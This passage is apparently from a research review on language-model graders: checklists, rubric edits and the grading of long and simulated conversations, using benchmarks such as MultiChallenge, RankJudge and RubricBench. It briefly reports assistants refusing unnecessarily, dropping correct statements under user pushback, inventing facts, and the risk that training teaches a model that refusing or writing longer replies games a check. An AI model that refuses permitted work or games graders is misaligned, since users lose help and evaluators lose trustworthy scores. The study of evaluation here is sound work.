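Using a checklist selectively can beat using it everywhere, perhaps because a grader that gives the same verdict ten times may have little to gain from a list, and the list can draw its attention to requirements that both answers meet. The difference between the two tasks may come partly from the human data. LLMBar's annotators agreed with each other over 90% of the time, but the correlation between the marks of InFoBench's experts was only 0.35 on the easy set and 0.52 on the hard one. With so little agreement between the experts and only 250 answers, a modest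 improvement would be hard to detect.

No kind of checklist was best for every grader and task. In the pairwise task, Specify was best for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, and TICK was best for three other graders. In the marking task, Specify was again best for GPT-4o, but TICK was best for no grader and worst for Qwen2.5-7B. Six of the eight graders did worst in the pairwise task without a checklist, so any of the checklists tested improved their results. However, GPT-4o, the strongest grader in the study, did worst with the self-refined checklists and better with no checklist.

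### Sensible questions that lower agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues next looked for the items responsible. They removed one item at a time from the checklists of their smallest grader, Qwen2.5-7B, and calculated:

Δ = |human score − score with the full list| − |human score − score without the item|

Suppose people give an answer 4.0 on average, and the grader gives it 3.0 with the full list and 3.6 with one item removed. Removing the item reduces the gap between the grader and people from 1.0 to 0.4, so Δ is 0.6. A positive Δ means the grader was closer to people without the item.

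In checklists that made the grader agree less with people, about 40% of the items had a positive Δ, though usually a small one. Furuhashi and colleagues then read 204 of the most harmful items and judged 87% of them to be usable questions. Of those, 77% matched a question that people had written for the same purpose.

They take this as a sign that human scoring is inconsistent. People may write down that a letter should have about 250 words, then give an overall mark without counting. A grader that does count will be further from the human mark. The low agreement among InfoBench's experts fits this reading, as does the way SummEval's raters treated fluency.

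But some checklist items may be flawed in ways that are easy to miss. One task was to identify the programming language of a short piece of code, and one checklist item was whether the answer recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C. An answer that just said "C" would fail that item despite doing everything the user asked. With this checklist, Qwen2.5-7B's score moved further from the human score.

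The grader may also have answered a good question wrongly. A small model can easily miscount 250 words, and the calculation above would then attribute the error to the item. Furuhashi and colleagues ran this analysis only with Qwen2.5-7B, so we can't tell from their results how many of the "harmful" items would be harmless with a more capable grader.

An item's effect can change from one checklist to another. For a task about making an email more professional, several checklists included the identical question "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" It moved the grader towards the human score in the baseline list and away from it in TICK's. Deleting items based on this measure alone would therefore be unwise.

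Having people mark the individual checklist items would help distinguish these explanations. If an expert passes an item that the grader fails, the grading is probably wrong. If both fail it but the expert still gives the answer 5 out of 5, the overall mark must depend on something else, and the developer has to decide whether the item matters.

### Which edits help

If some wordings work better than others, editing the criteria may bring a grader's scores closer to people's with less effort than adding criteria. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested edited rubrics on school essays and InFoBench answers in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. People had scored the material with the original rubrics, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored it with both the original and edited versions. Agreement between the models and people tended to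 rise when the rubric included representative examples and background information, and when the model judged each criterion in a separate call, but tended to fall when the criteria were complex.

Agreement with people also depended on how the scores were combined. One essay counted as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule avoids having to choose weights, but it doesn't let brilliant ideas make up for poor spelling, as human raters could when they gave an overall mark. Such strict rules tended to lower agreement with people.

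An edit that helps one grader can hurt another. Huynh and colleagues had models grade a set of argumentative essays in separate calls, then added more context and three example essays (one strong, one middling and one weak). GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with people rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for organisation and from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice. Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.53 for organisation and from 0.55 to 0.51 for word choice. Using fewer examples can also hurt. When GPT-4o's overall rubric for these essays was cut to three examples, its correlation with people fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

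Both of these graders date from 2024. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used newer ones: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They wanted to know whether graders' disagreements could show where a rubric needs clarifying, which would save the cost of new human labels.

They first split each rubric into separate criteria and had all five graders apply them to a small set of texts. Opus then rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, using the disputed cases and the graders' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five graders had passed or failed. Almost any edit with examples might raise agreement, so Opus also edited the same number of other criteria in the same way as a control.

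On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders from 0.58 to 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the control edits did not raise it. Agreement with the human experts stayed about the same, with the Kendall correlation changing by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and USR (a set of human ratings for Topical-Chat replies), neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

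The likely reason is that Opus could not know what the human raters had meant. If the graders differ over how long a "concise" reply can be, Opus can get them to agree by writing "at most 100 words" into the rubric, but that limit is wrong if most of the raters had 200 in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

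Agreement with people was slightly higher with their control edits than with the targeted ones in all three datasets, though chance could explain each difference. Splitting the rubric into a list, before any rewriting, didn't improve agreement either. On SummEval, the correlation with experts fell from 0.50 to 0.48, which could also be chance. The graders still gave one overall mark on SummEval instead of counting yes answers, so this isn't a test of checklist scoring. But it suggests that strong graders gain little from seeing the same criteria as a list.

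Han and Kim also describe two related studies. In ResearchRubrics (2025), concrete examples helped, but having a model elaborate the criteria lowered agreement with people. CalibratedRubric (2026) also uses disagreement among graders, but drops the disputed items instead of rewriting them, which raised agreement with human labels. Dropping an item loses whatever it measured, but rewriting it without human guidance may replace it with something people never asked for.

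Repeated rewriting can ruin a checklist without the graders showing any sign of it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gave the same answers on 97% to 98% of individual checks. Opus then revised one checklist over four rounds with the changes left untested, and one performance measure fell from at least 97% to 5.6% under all three graders. Testing each revision before accepting it kept every measure within 6 points of its starting value.

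### When a checklist earns its cost

A checklist is most clearly worth its cost when a small model will grade many answers to the same prompts. Wei and colleagues spent $2.87 using GPT-4o to write checklists for all of WildBench. Grading one model's answers then cost about 7 cents with Llama-3-8B, compared with $3.40 for holistic grading by GPT-4o. The saving is trivial for a single model, but for 1,000 models or versions the total is $71 with Llama-3-8B and $3,400 with GPT-4o.

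With a strong grader, the case for a checklist depends more on the task. If the prompt has definite requirements that the grader might overlook, even one question can bring its grades closer to human judgements, as the gain from MultiChallenge's questions suggests. If the human ratings reflect a general impression, a long checklist may move the grader further from them. A developer might still use one to see which requirement an answer failed, but not to improve agreement with people.

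Longer checklists seem to improve correlation with human ratings only slightly. Lee and colleagues' 15 human-written questions for SummEval, which covered all four qualities, had an average correlation of 0.46. With GPT-4o's additions, the full lists had 113 questions and reached 0.48. Learning a separate weight for each question from human ratings didn't reliably help either.

Selective use of a checklist improves accuracy for only some graders. It doesn't save money, at least as Furuhashi and colleagues tested it, because deciding whether a case needs a checklist takes ten judgements without one.

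The best kind of checklist depends on the grader and the task, so the best way to choose is probably to run a trial. A developer can collect human verdicts on a few hundred answers, have the model grade them with no checklist, a short one and a longer one, and keep the cheapest option that agrees with the human verdicts nearly as well as the best one does. The trial needs repeating when the grader changes, because a checklist that helped GPT-4o may not help its successor.

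## Can the grader judge the last answer in a long conversation?

The quality of a late reply often depends on earlier messages, so a developer has to decide how much of the conversation to show the grader and in what form.

When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns of MT-Bench conversations into separate prompts, GPT-4 mixed up earlier replies. They greatly reduced these mix-ups by putting both full conversations in one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question, but they give no count.

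MT-Bench is an easy case because a follow-up like "Rewrite your previous response" identifies the message that matters. In a longer conversation, the grader may have to work out without such a cue that a remark from several messages ago determines whether the reply is acceptable.

### What a late reply depends on

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 test conversations built around four kinds of dependence on earlier messages. The conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words, with a maximum of ten turns. Each ends with a user message that the tested model has to answer.

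Of these, 69 test instruction retention, where the user gives an instruction at the start that applies throughout. One user organising a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 and later asks for historical films. Another 113 test inference memory, the use of a fact that the user mentioned earlier. Someone looking for an Italian restaurant in Chicago adds "Btw she has nut allergies" about a girlfriend, then asks in the last message for dessert recipes to make at home, without mentioning the allergy.

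The 41 conversations on versioned editing involve a text that has changed several times. One user wants to go back to a schedule from before a workshop's finishing time changed, so the model has to identify that version and copy it accurately. The remaining 50 test self-coherence, meaning that a model shouldn't drop a correct statement just because the user seems to disagree. In one, the chatbot tells the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. Most leading models agreed when the user later said that, now it was connected, the only thing left was to choose a book.

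Language models drafted the conversations, with one playing the user and trying to get another to make a mistake. Human editors then revised or discarded the drafts. They kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it.

### One question in place of the history

As a baseline, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave a grader the whole conversation, the new reply and general pass/fail criteria for the conversation's category. Its verdicts rarely matched those of human raters.

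Their own method takes the history away. The person who finishes a conversation also writes one yes/no question that a grader can answer from the final reply alone. For the desserts, the question is whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. With GPT-4o as the grader, agreement with people rose in every category:

| Category | Conversations | Full history, general criteria | Final reply, one question |
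|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 44.4% | 92.3% |
| Inference memory | 113 | 37.5% | 94.6% |
| Versioned editing | 41 | 31.8% | 94.9% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 31.1% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 273 | 37.3% | 94.0% |

The models' overall scores also came out almost the same:

| Model | Human raters | GPT-4o with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 42.8% |
| o1-preview | 37.2% | 35.7% |
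| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Mistral Large | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 12.9% |

The order is identical, and no score differs by more than 1.6 points. Scores within a single category can differ more. On instruction retention, people passed 34.3% of o1-preview's answers and GPT-4o passed 28.6%, though this is a difference of only four conversations. The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so a conversation about versioned editing counts almost three times as much as one about inference memory.

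### What lies behind 94% and 37%

Both agreement figures depend on how few answers passed. On average, people passed about 23% of the six models' answers. The rate is low mainly because the editors kept conversations that these same models had failed. A grader that failed every answer without reading it would have agreed with people about 77% of the time.

The 94% is still good. Six models answered 273 conversations each, which makes 1,638 answers, and the published percentages correspond to about 382 passes from people and 381 from GPT-4o. If the agreement figure comes from the same verdicts, they disagreed on about 99 answers:

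| | Human: pass | Human: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o: pass** | 332 | 49 |
| **GPT-4o: fail** | 50 | 1,207 |

These counts are estimates from published averages; Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't report them. They imply a kappa of about 0.83, well above the 0.59 for LexRubric and 0.63 for MSI-Bench. GPT-4o failed about 13% of the answers that people passed, and passed about 4% of those that people failed. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out, so the scores in the previous table are close even though people and GPT-4o disagreed on 16 or 17 answers per model.

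For the grader that read the full history, the averages give only a range. Let *g* be the share of good answers that it passed and *b* the share of bad answers that it passed, going by the human verdicts. Then:

agreement = 0.233*g* + 0.767(1 − *b*)

The grader's agreement with people was 0.373, lower than a coin toss would have achieved. At that level of agreement, *b*, the share of bad answers it wrongly passed, is 0.82 if it passed every good answer and 0.51 if it passed none. The true share is probably near the top of that range, since a grader this lenient is unlikely to have failed many good answers. Its kappa was at most about 0.1.

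But one grader had the history and general criteria, while the other had a specific question and no history. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't report a test with both the history and the specific question, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o had trouble with the long transcript or the general criteria were too vague.

### The work that the question's author has already done

A grader working from the transcript has to notice the allergy, see that it applies to the new request for desserts, and check the ingredients. The person who wrote the question had already done the first two, so the 94% is evidence that GPT-4o can check a reply for a named fault, but not that it can follow a conversation.

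The remaining check can still be difficult. It can require knowing that marzipan contains almonds or, for the children's festival, knowing the age rating of every film in the reply. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose question was too hard for the models of the time to grade, and are keeping them private until a model can grade them. This is reasonable for a benchmark that others will run automatically, but it means the 94% applies only to conversations that are fairly easy to grade.

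A single question also covers very little of what makes a reply useful. A refusal would pass a check for nuts, as would a recipe for onion soup or a cake recipe without quantities. Such replies can't have been common among the six models, unless the human raters passed them too. They would matter more in training, where a model could learn that refusing is a safe way to pass.

The question about nuts also has the reversed wording that causes trouble in longer checklists. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues generally count "yes" as a pass, but here "yes" means that the recipes contain nuts. The scoring has to reverse the answer, or recipes with nuts would pass.

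Versioned editing is probably the hardest category to reduce to one question. A short question can check that the workshop finishes at the right time, but it can hardly check that the model left the rest of the schedule unchanged. A longer checklist can cover more of the text. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a grader applies the same criteria to a research report and its revision to find out what the revision broke. Two of the researchers looked at 30 criteria the grader had marked as met in the first version and unmet in the second. They agreed with at least 95% of the verdicts on each version, so rewording doesn't seem to have misled the grader. However, they checked only damage the grader had reported, so the check can't show how much the grader missed.

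### The same questions with a different grader

A human-written question doesn't make the choice of grader unimportant. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, GPT-4o often misgraded MultiChallenge replies. OpenAI's staff found that o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, was much more accurate on the samples they inspected. They published scores from both graders:

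| Model | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% |

Every model scored 5 to 16 points higher with o3-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 nano moved from last place to second last, and GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o shrank from the 10.5 points in OpenAI's announcement to 6.3.

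Shifts this large are hard to reconcile with the earlier 94%. If o3-mini's pass rate of 31.1% for GPT-4.1 nano was correct, GPT-4o should have passed about 30% of the replies, given the error rates estimated above. It passed 15%. Either GPT-4o was much less accurate on these newer models than on the original six, or o3-mini was too lenient. OpenAI doesn't report how often either grader's judgements matched human ones, so its figures can't show which.

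Scale AI, the company behind MultiChallenge, has since replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that agreement with people is more than five percentage points higher than with the previous pipeline, but give neither the old level nor the new one. If the old level was 94%, the new one would be about 99%, which leaves almost no room for mistakes by the human raters. It seems more likely that agreement had fallen below 94% by then, perhaps because the models being graded had changed. Some of the gain may also come from revisions to 54 of the conversations, a fifth of the benchmark, in which Gupta and Siegel tightened questions and removed cases where several replies could count as correct.

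The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page lists GPT-4.1 at 39.4%, which is close to its score with GPT-4o as the grader and well below its score with o3-mini as the grader. This would suggest that o3-mini was too lenient only if Scale regraded GPT-4.1 after changing the grader and the questions, and the page doesn't make clear whether it did.

The best model on that leaderboard, Muse Spark, scores 75.5%. On answers from a model this good, a grader that passed everything would agree with people about three quarters of the time, so a grader could now reach high raw agreement by being too lenient instead of too strict.

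A single yes-or-no verdict per conversation also does little to explain surprising scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.0% without extended reasoning and 37.2% with the maximum amount. The extra reasoning may have made the model worse at using the conversation, or something may have gone wrong in the test, but we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

### Several items for a spoken conversation

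Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (*Audio MultiChallenge*, 2025) adapted the benchmark for voice assistants and replaced its single question with a short checklist. They recorded 47 people in 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight turns. The checklists contain 1,712 yes/no items in total, just under four per conversation, and a reply passes only if it meets every item on its conversation's checklist.

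They kept instruction retention, inference memory and self-coherence, and replaced versioned editing with voice editing, where speakers change their minds aloud. For example, a user might ask for four of something and correct it to six in the same message. The tested model receives the user's messages as recordings and the assistant's earlier replies as text. The grader then checks the text of the model's answer to the last message.

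In some conversations, a good answer depends on a sound in an earlier message. Heavy rain in the background, for example, should influence a later suggestion about what to wear. A grader that reads only text can't detect the rain, but it can check for a waterproof coat if the person who wrote the checklist item heard the rain and included the coat. This is the clearest case of a human author identifying the relevant context for the grader in advance.

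To test the graders, people marked one reply per conversation against its checklist. The replies came from GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gosai and colleagues then compared six graders with these verdicts:

| Grader | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.77 |

All six graders agree well with people, with macro F1 between 0.88 and 0.94. The kappa estimated for MultiChallenge, about 0.83, falls within the range of their kappas. Gosai and colleagues chose o4-mini as their main grader, though GPT-5 mini did almost exactly as well.

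The people and the graders used the same checklists, so their agreement shows that they apply the items in much the same way, but not that the items cover everything a user would care about. Gosai and colleagues also don't report how often two people agreed, so we can't compare the graders' agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

A reply must meet every item to pass, so small grading errors add up. The two models' replies met roughly 73% of items on average, and at that rate a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to raw agreement of about 95%. If errors are independent, o4-mini would match the human verdicts on every item for only about four in five replies. Some of its errors wouldn't change the overall result, because a reply that misses one item fails regardless of the others.

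The checklist gives more detail than a single question. Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.7% of the conversations but met 82.5% of the items on average, so many of its failures were partial. The checklist also let Gosai and colleagues sort the items by type. They found that models do worse with conditional instructions, such as changing format after a certain phrase, than with instructions that always apply.

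A checklist could also catch the refusal that contains no nuts, as long as one item requires a recipe. But Gosai and colleagues told their writers to leave out the last message's general requirements and include only those that connect it with the skill under test. Some items are exclusions, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products", which an empty reply would meet, so a checklist containing only exclusions would have the same weakness as the question about nuts.

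The exclusions are partly meant to stop models from scoring well by saying more. Even so, models with longer replies met more items, and the relationship was roughly linear. Gosai and colleagues read some of Gemini's replies and found no sign that length was the main reason for its high scores. They think Gemini scored well because it was better at keeping track of the conversation.

As in PRBench, every model answers after the same fixed history. This may make the test easier, because the earlier replies already follow the user's instructions and the tested model can imitate them. Gosai and colleagues suggest this as a reason why instruction retention held steady or improved in longer recordings. Scores did not fall in either benchmark as the number of turns rose, but the conversations had at most ten turns, so these results provide little evidence about very long ones.

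### Do newer graders still need the question?

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o graded badly from the full history because it couldn't handle the conversations itself. People had passed only 12.5% of its answers. That argument is weaker now that the best models pass around 70% or more, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the current grader, passes only 53.6% when it answers the conversations itself. A grader may not need to be able to write a good answer to recognise one.

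The obvious test is to repeat the 37% experiment with a newer grader, but neither Gupta and Siegel nor Gosai and colleagues report doing so. Both kept the human-written criteria. So did AdvancedIF, another benchmark from 2025. *ComplexIF* (2026) describes its criteria as yes/no and its prompts as human-written, some of them multi-turn.

The best indirect evidence comes from RubricBench, where graders pick the better of two answers. In addition to the models mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested several stronger ones:

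| Grader | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human-written checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The three graders did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing when they had no checklist or wrote their own. A human-written checklist raised their accuracy by between 22 and 28 points. They could evidently apply good criteria but had trouble working out which criteria mattered, which anyone writing a MultiChallenge question also has to do.

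One prompt in RubricBench, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human checklist rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's own checklist is about the calculation, so the grader preferred an answer that assumed 3% and worked out a total. A grader reading a long conversation could make a similar mistake if the rate was in an earlier message and its checklist left it out.

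RubricBench isn't a test of long conversations, however, and its pairs are unusually hard, so a human-written question may help less in ordinary conversations.

There is also evidence that a grader can use the history without a question written for each conversation. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes the right kind of conversational move. If a user says "Got it" after an explanation, the model should acknowledge this instead of explaining further. The grader, a 2024 version of Mistral Large, reads the whole transcript but only has to label the last turn, for example as an answer, a repetition or an acknowledgement. Fixed rules then determine which labels pass.

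The grader chose the same label as a human annotator on 78% of 60 replies. They agreed more often on whether a reply passed or failed (95%, kappa 0.90), because several labels can lead to the same result. With so few replies and only one annotator, the true pass-or-fail agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

The grader needs the history for some of these labels. For example, it can't distinguish a repetition from a paraphrase without the previous reply. But the transcripts are short, many turns are about one sentence long, and the relevant message is usually close by. The labels also don't measure the quality of the content. When a user asks an ordinary question, either an answer or a refusal satisfies the rules.

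The grader in MSI-Bench is given both a transcript and specific items, which is closer to the combination that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues didn't report. Its kappa of 0.63 is lower than the figures for MultiChallenge and its audio version, but the conversations, items and raters were all different, so the transcript isn't necessarily the cause.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by planning the conversation in advance. In *SEQUOR* (2026), the grader checks each instruction still in force at every turn. The benchmark supplies these instructions, so the grader doesn't have to search for them as it would in a real user's conversation.

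Writing questions for real conversations would take a lot of time. Trained editors spent an average of 73.6 minutes turning each model-written draft into a finished MultiChallenge conversation with its question, or about 335 hours for all 273. Only part of that time went on the question, but a company with thousands of conversations a day still couldn't have a person write one for each. It would have to use general criteria or model-written questions, and the 94% agreement doesn't apply to either.

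## Can the grader judge a whole conversation?

MultiChallenge gives every model the same stored history and scores only the last reply. Such a test misses faults that happen earlier or involve several replies, such as a chatbot contradicting in its fifth reply what it said in its second, or forgetting an instruction halfway through. To catch them, a grader has to read everything the model wrote, usually without a human-written question showing where to look.

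It is also hard to give every model the same conversation. If a model asks for more details instead of answering, the user's stored second message may no longer make sense. Developers therefore often have another language model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. Each tested model then has a different conversation, so developers can't write checklist items in advance about the details of later turns.

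### Fixed and simulated conversations

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that can call outside tools, such as sports databases. In one case, the simulated user asked when "a big game coming up soon" would take place. It was meant to be asking about a Lakers basketball game in October, but mentioned the team and month only later in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini didn't ask which game the user meant and named a playoff game in July. GPT-OSS-120B did ask, found no dates and made up an October schedule. The simulated user accepted this, so its next two questions were about the made-up game and its last was about vegetarian food there. Gemma 4 31B asked and then answered from its search results. A grader comparing these models is therefore comparing answers to different questions from the second question on.

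The simulated user can make mistakes too. When GPT-4o-mini gave up on finding the date, the simulated user supplied a date and an opponent that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Gholami and colleagues had the model behind the simulated user check and rewrite its own messages before sending them, but the check missed the invented game. In a separate test, the checker flagged 43% of 1,272 draft messages, and in a blind comparison of 120 rewritten messages with their drafts, human annotators preferred the rewrite 76 times.

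Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about missing or contradictory details in scientific requests, such as the boundary conditions of a simulation. Across three different simulated users, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correct specification in 72.5% to 78.8% of the same 80 cases. The difference is only five cases and could easily be chance.

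*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. It describes an Anthropic tool for measuring how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The researchers instructed a model to become more and more peppy and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The two differed by about six points on a ten-point scale with most simulated users, but by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user. The grader was the same throughout, so GPT-5 was apparently bad at bringing the behaviour out.

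A fixed conversation avoids the variation between simulated ones, but it doesn't show how a model's own earlier mistakes affect later turns. Repeating a simulated conversation several times averages out chance differences, but not the simulator's consistent tendencies.

None of the studies in this section scores conversations by counting the items met on an ordinary checklist. Somasekharan and colleagues come closest, because their grader gets a list of the details missing from each request and gives yes/no verdicts. Gholami and colleagues use a yes/no verdict on whether the model fulfilled each request, plus five-level scales for quality. The grader in Bloom gives a mark from 1 to 10, and the one in *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives marks from 1 to 5. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has graders choose between two conversations. The results show how well graders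 judge long conversations, but checklist grading might do better or worse.

### Finding one planted fault

For RankJudge, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations in which a user asks about a document: a machine-learning paper, a biomedical article or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair is meant to be free of faults. The other has exactly one fault, in one reply, of one of seven types:

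| Fault | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts a correct statement from an earlier reply |
| Evasion | Talks around the question without the details the user needs |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer among less important points |
| Fabrication | Makes up an answer that isn't in the document |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an instruction the user gave early on |
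| Missed clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that the document states |

The good conversation has to give the assistant the same opportunity to make the mistake as the bad one. If the fault is fabrication, for example, the user in both conversations asks a question that the document doesn't answer, and the better assistant says so. Otherwise a grader could spot the worse conversation from the user's questions alone.

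The grader gets both conversations, the document and definitions of the seven faults. It must identify the worse conversation, the turn with the fault and the type of fault, and it gets credit only if all three are right. With three turns per conversation, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance (2 × 3 × 7) of being right.

This scoring is strict, sometimes too strict. In one conversation, the user asks whether "those little indicator things" in a training method are learned. The assistant explains what they do but says it can't tell from the material whether they are learned, although the paper states that they aren't. GPT-OSS-20B picked the right conversation and the right turn but labelled the fault evasion instead of unnecessary refusal, so it got no credit. Tang and colleagues concede that its label was defensible.

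The prompt makes the task easier than ordinary grading in another way, by stating that the worse conversation has exactly one bad reply. A real conversation may have several or none.

Tang and colleagues tested 21 graders and rated them on the Elo scale, as in chess, with each pair of conversations as an opponent. A grader with rating *G* solves a pair with difficulty *D* with probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*D* − *G*) ÷ 400))

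Unnecessary refusals were among the easiest faults, with a median difficulty of 849, and missed clarifications were the hardest, at 1525. Putting these values into the formula gives an idea of what the ratings mean:

| Grader | Rating | Typical unnecessary refusal | Typical missed clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | over 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | over 99% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 99% | 73% |
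| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The best and worst graders are nearly 1,200 points apart, and price is a poor guide to how a grader ranks. Gemma 4 31B costs less than a tenth as much per pair as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scores 264 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro but above Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of the 1,200 points reflect trouble naming faults rather than finding them. When Tang and colleagues removed the type of fault from the criterion, the gaps between graders shrank, but their ranking hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.97).

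Weak graders mostly got the type wrong in the same way, by choosing evasion too often. About 17% of the pairs contain an evasion, but the weakest grader's rate was 41.6 percentage points higher, so it chose evasion more than half the time. It also failed to identify many cases of unnecessary refusal and missed clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate for each fault was within two percentage points of the true rate. The prompt warned graders not to default to the most common or obvious category, but this evidently didn't help the weak ones. A developer who used a weak grader to find out what goes wrong in a chatbot's conversations would see many evasions reported, whatever the real problem was.

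### Four prompts that didn't help

Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th, well behind the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and barely ahead of Haiku 4.5. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts to correct them. One gave hints about commonly confused faults, another made the grader weigh two or three possible faults before choosing, and a third added decision rules. The fourth had the grader first answer five yes/no questions, such as whether the user's question was really ambiguous, and use the answers to rule out faults.

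None of the four brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability and that developers should switch graders instead.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They suspect that Opus 4.7 did badly because it sets its own amount of thinking and often stops too early. It averaged 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they left every model's thinking at the provider's default, so they didn't test whether a higher setting would have fixed the problem. The last prompt is also only weak evidence about checklists, because its five questions were for classifying a fault rather than scoring a conversation.

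The result with a different author makes a fixed limit on the model's ability even less likely.

### A different author for the conversations

GPT-5.5, which came second, had also written and checked all the conversations. Tang and colleagues therefore had Opus 4.7 write a second, smaller set. After filtering, this set had 107 pairs on which the graders disagreed.

| Grader | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote them |
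|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other graders kept nearly the same order. Without the two authors, the Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.906, so only about 8 of the 171 pairs of graders switched order.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, which usually means that a grader favours its own answer over another model's. Here the same model wrote both conversations in a pair, so a preference for its own style can't help a grader choose between them. More likely, a grader finds a fault more easily when its criteria for that fault match those of the model that wrote the conversation. Opus 4.7 might, for instance, distinguish evasion from refusal in the same way when it writes as when it grades.

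Opus 4.7 could clearly do the task well on some conversations. A developer who tests graders on planted faults should use a model that isn't one of the graders to write the faults, or at least use more than one author.

### What the human audit checked

Tang and colleagues audited 120 of the pairs themselves to see whether each contained the intended fault and no other, but they didn't have people take the test. They found problems with 17 pairs, 11 of which involved missed clarifications. This isn't surprising, because careful readers may well disagree about whether a question was ambiguous enough for the assistant to ask for clarification.

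Most of the 17 bad pairs were among the hardest for the graders. Tang and colleagues removed all 17, then dropped the hardest 5% of the rest, which left 652. The second step probably removed some mislabelled pairs along with some that were difficult but correct. The ranking is almost identical with the hardest pairs included (Spearman 0.997 or higher).

The number of bad pairs that remain is less clear. According to the main text, the 120 were a random sample, but according to an appendix, auditors checked only pairs already suspected of having bad labels. If the sample was random, around 50 of the 652 remaining pairs probably still have problems, but far fewer should if it came from the suspected pairs.

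The auditors could also see the intended answer and all 21 graders' verdicts and reasoning before they decided, and only one person checked each pair. The audit is a reasonable check on the labels, but it doesn't show how well people would do at the graders' task. People who read the two conversations without the answer might struggle to spot many of these faults, which GPT-5.5 was told to make hard to notice. A high rating therefore means a grader finds the faults another model planted, but it doesn't measure how often the grader would agree with a human reader.

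Planting faults also over-represents the ones that are easy to plant. GPT-5.5 produced 174 pairs meant to include a disorganised reply, but the automatic check rejected 130 of them, usually because the reply was still clear. The final set has only 30 such pairs, compared with 140 that include an unnecessary refusal.

### One mark for a conversation

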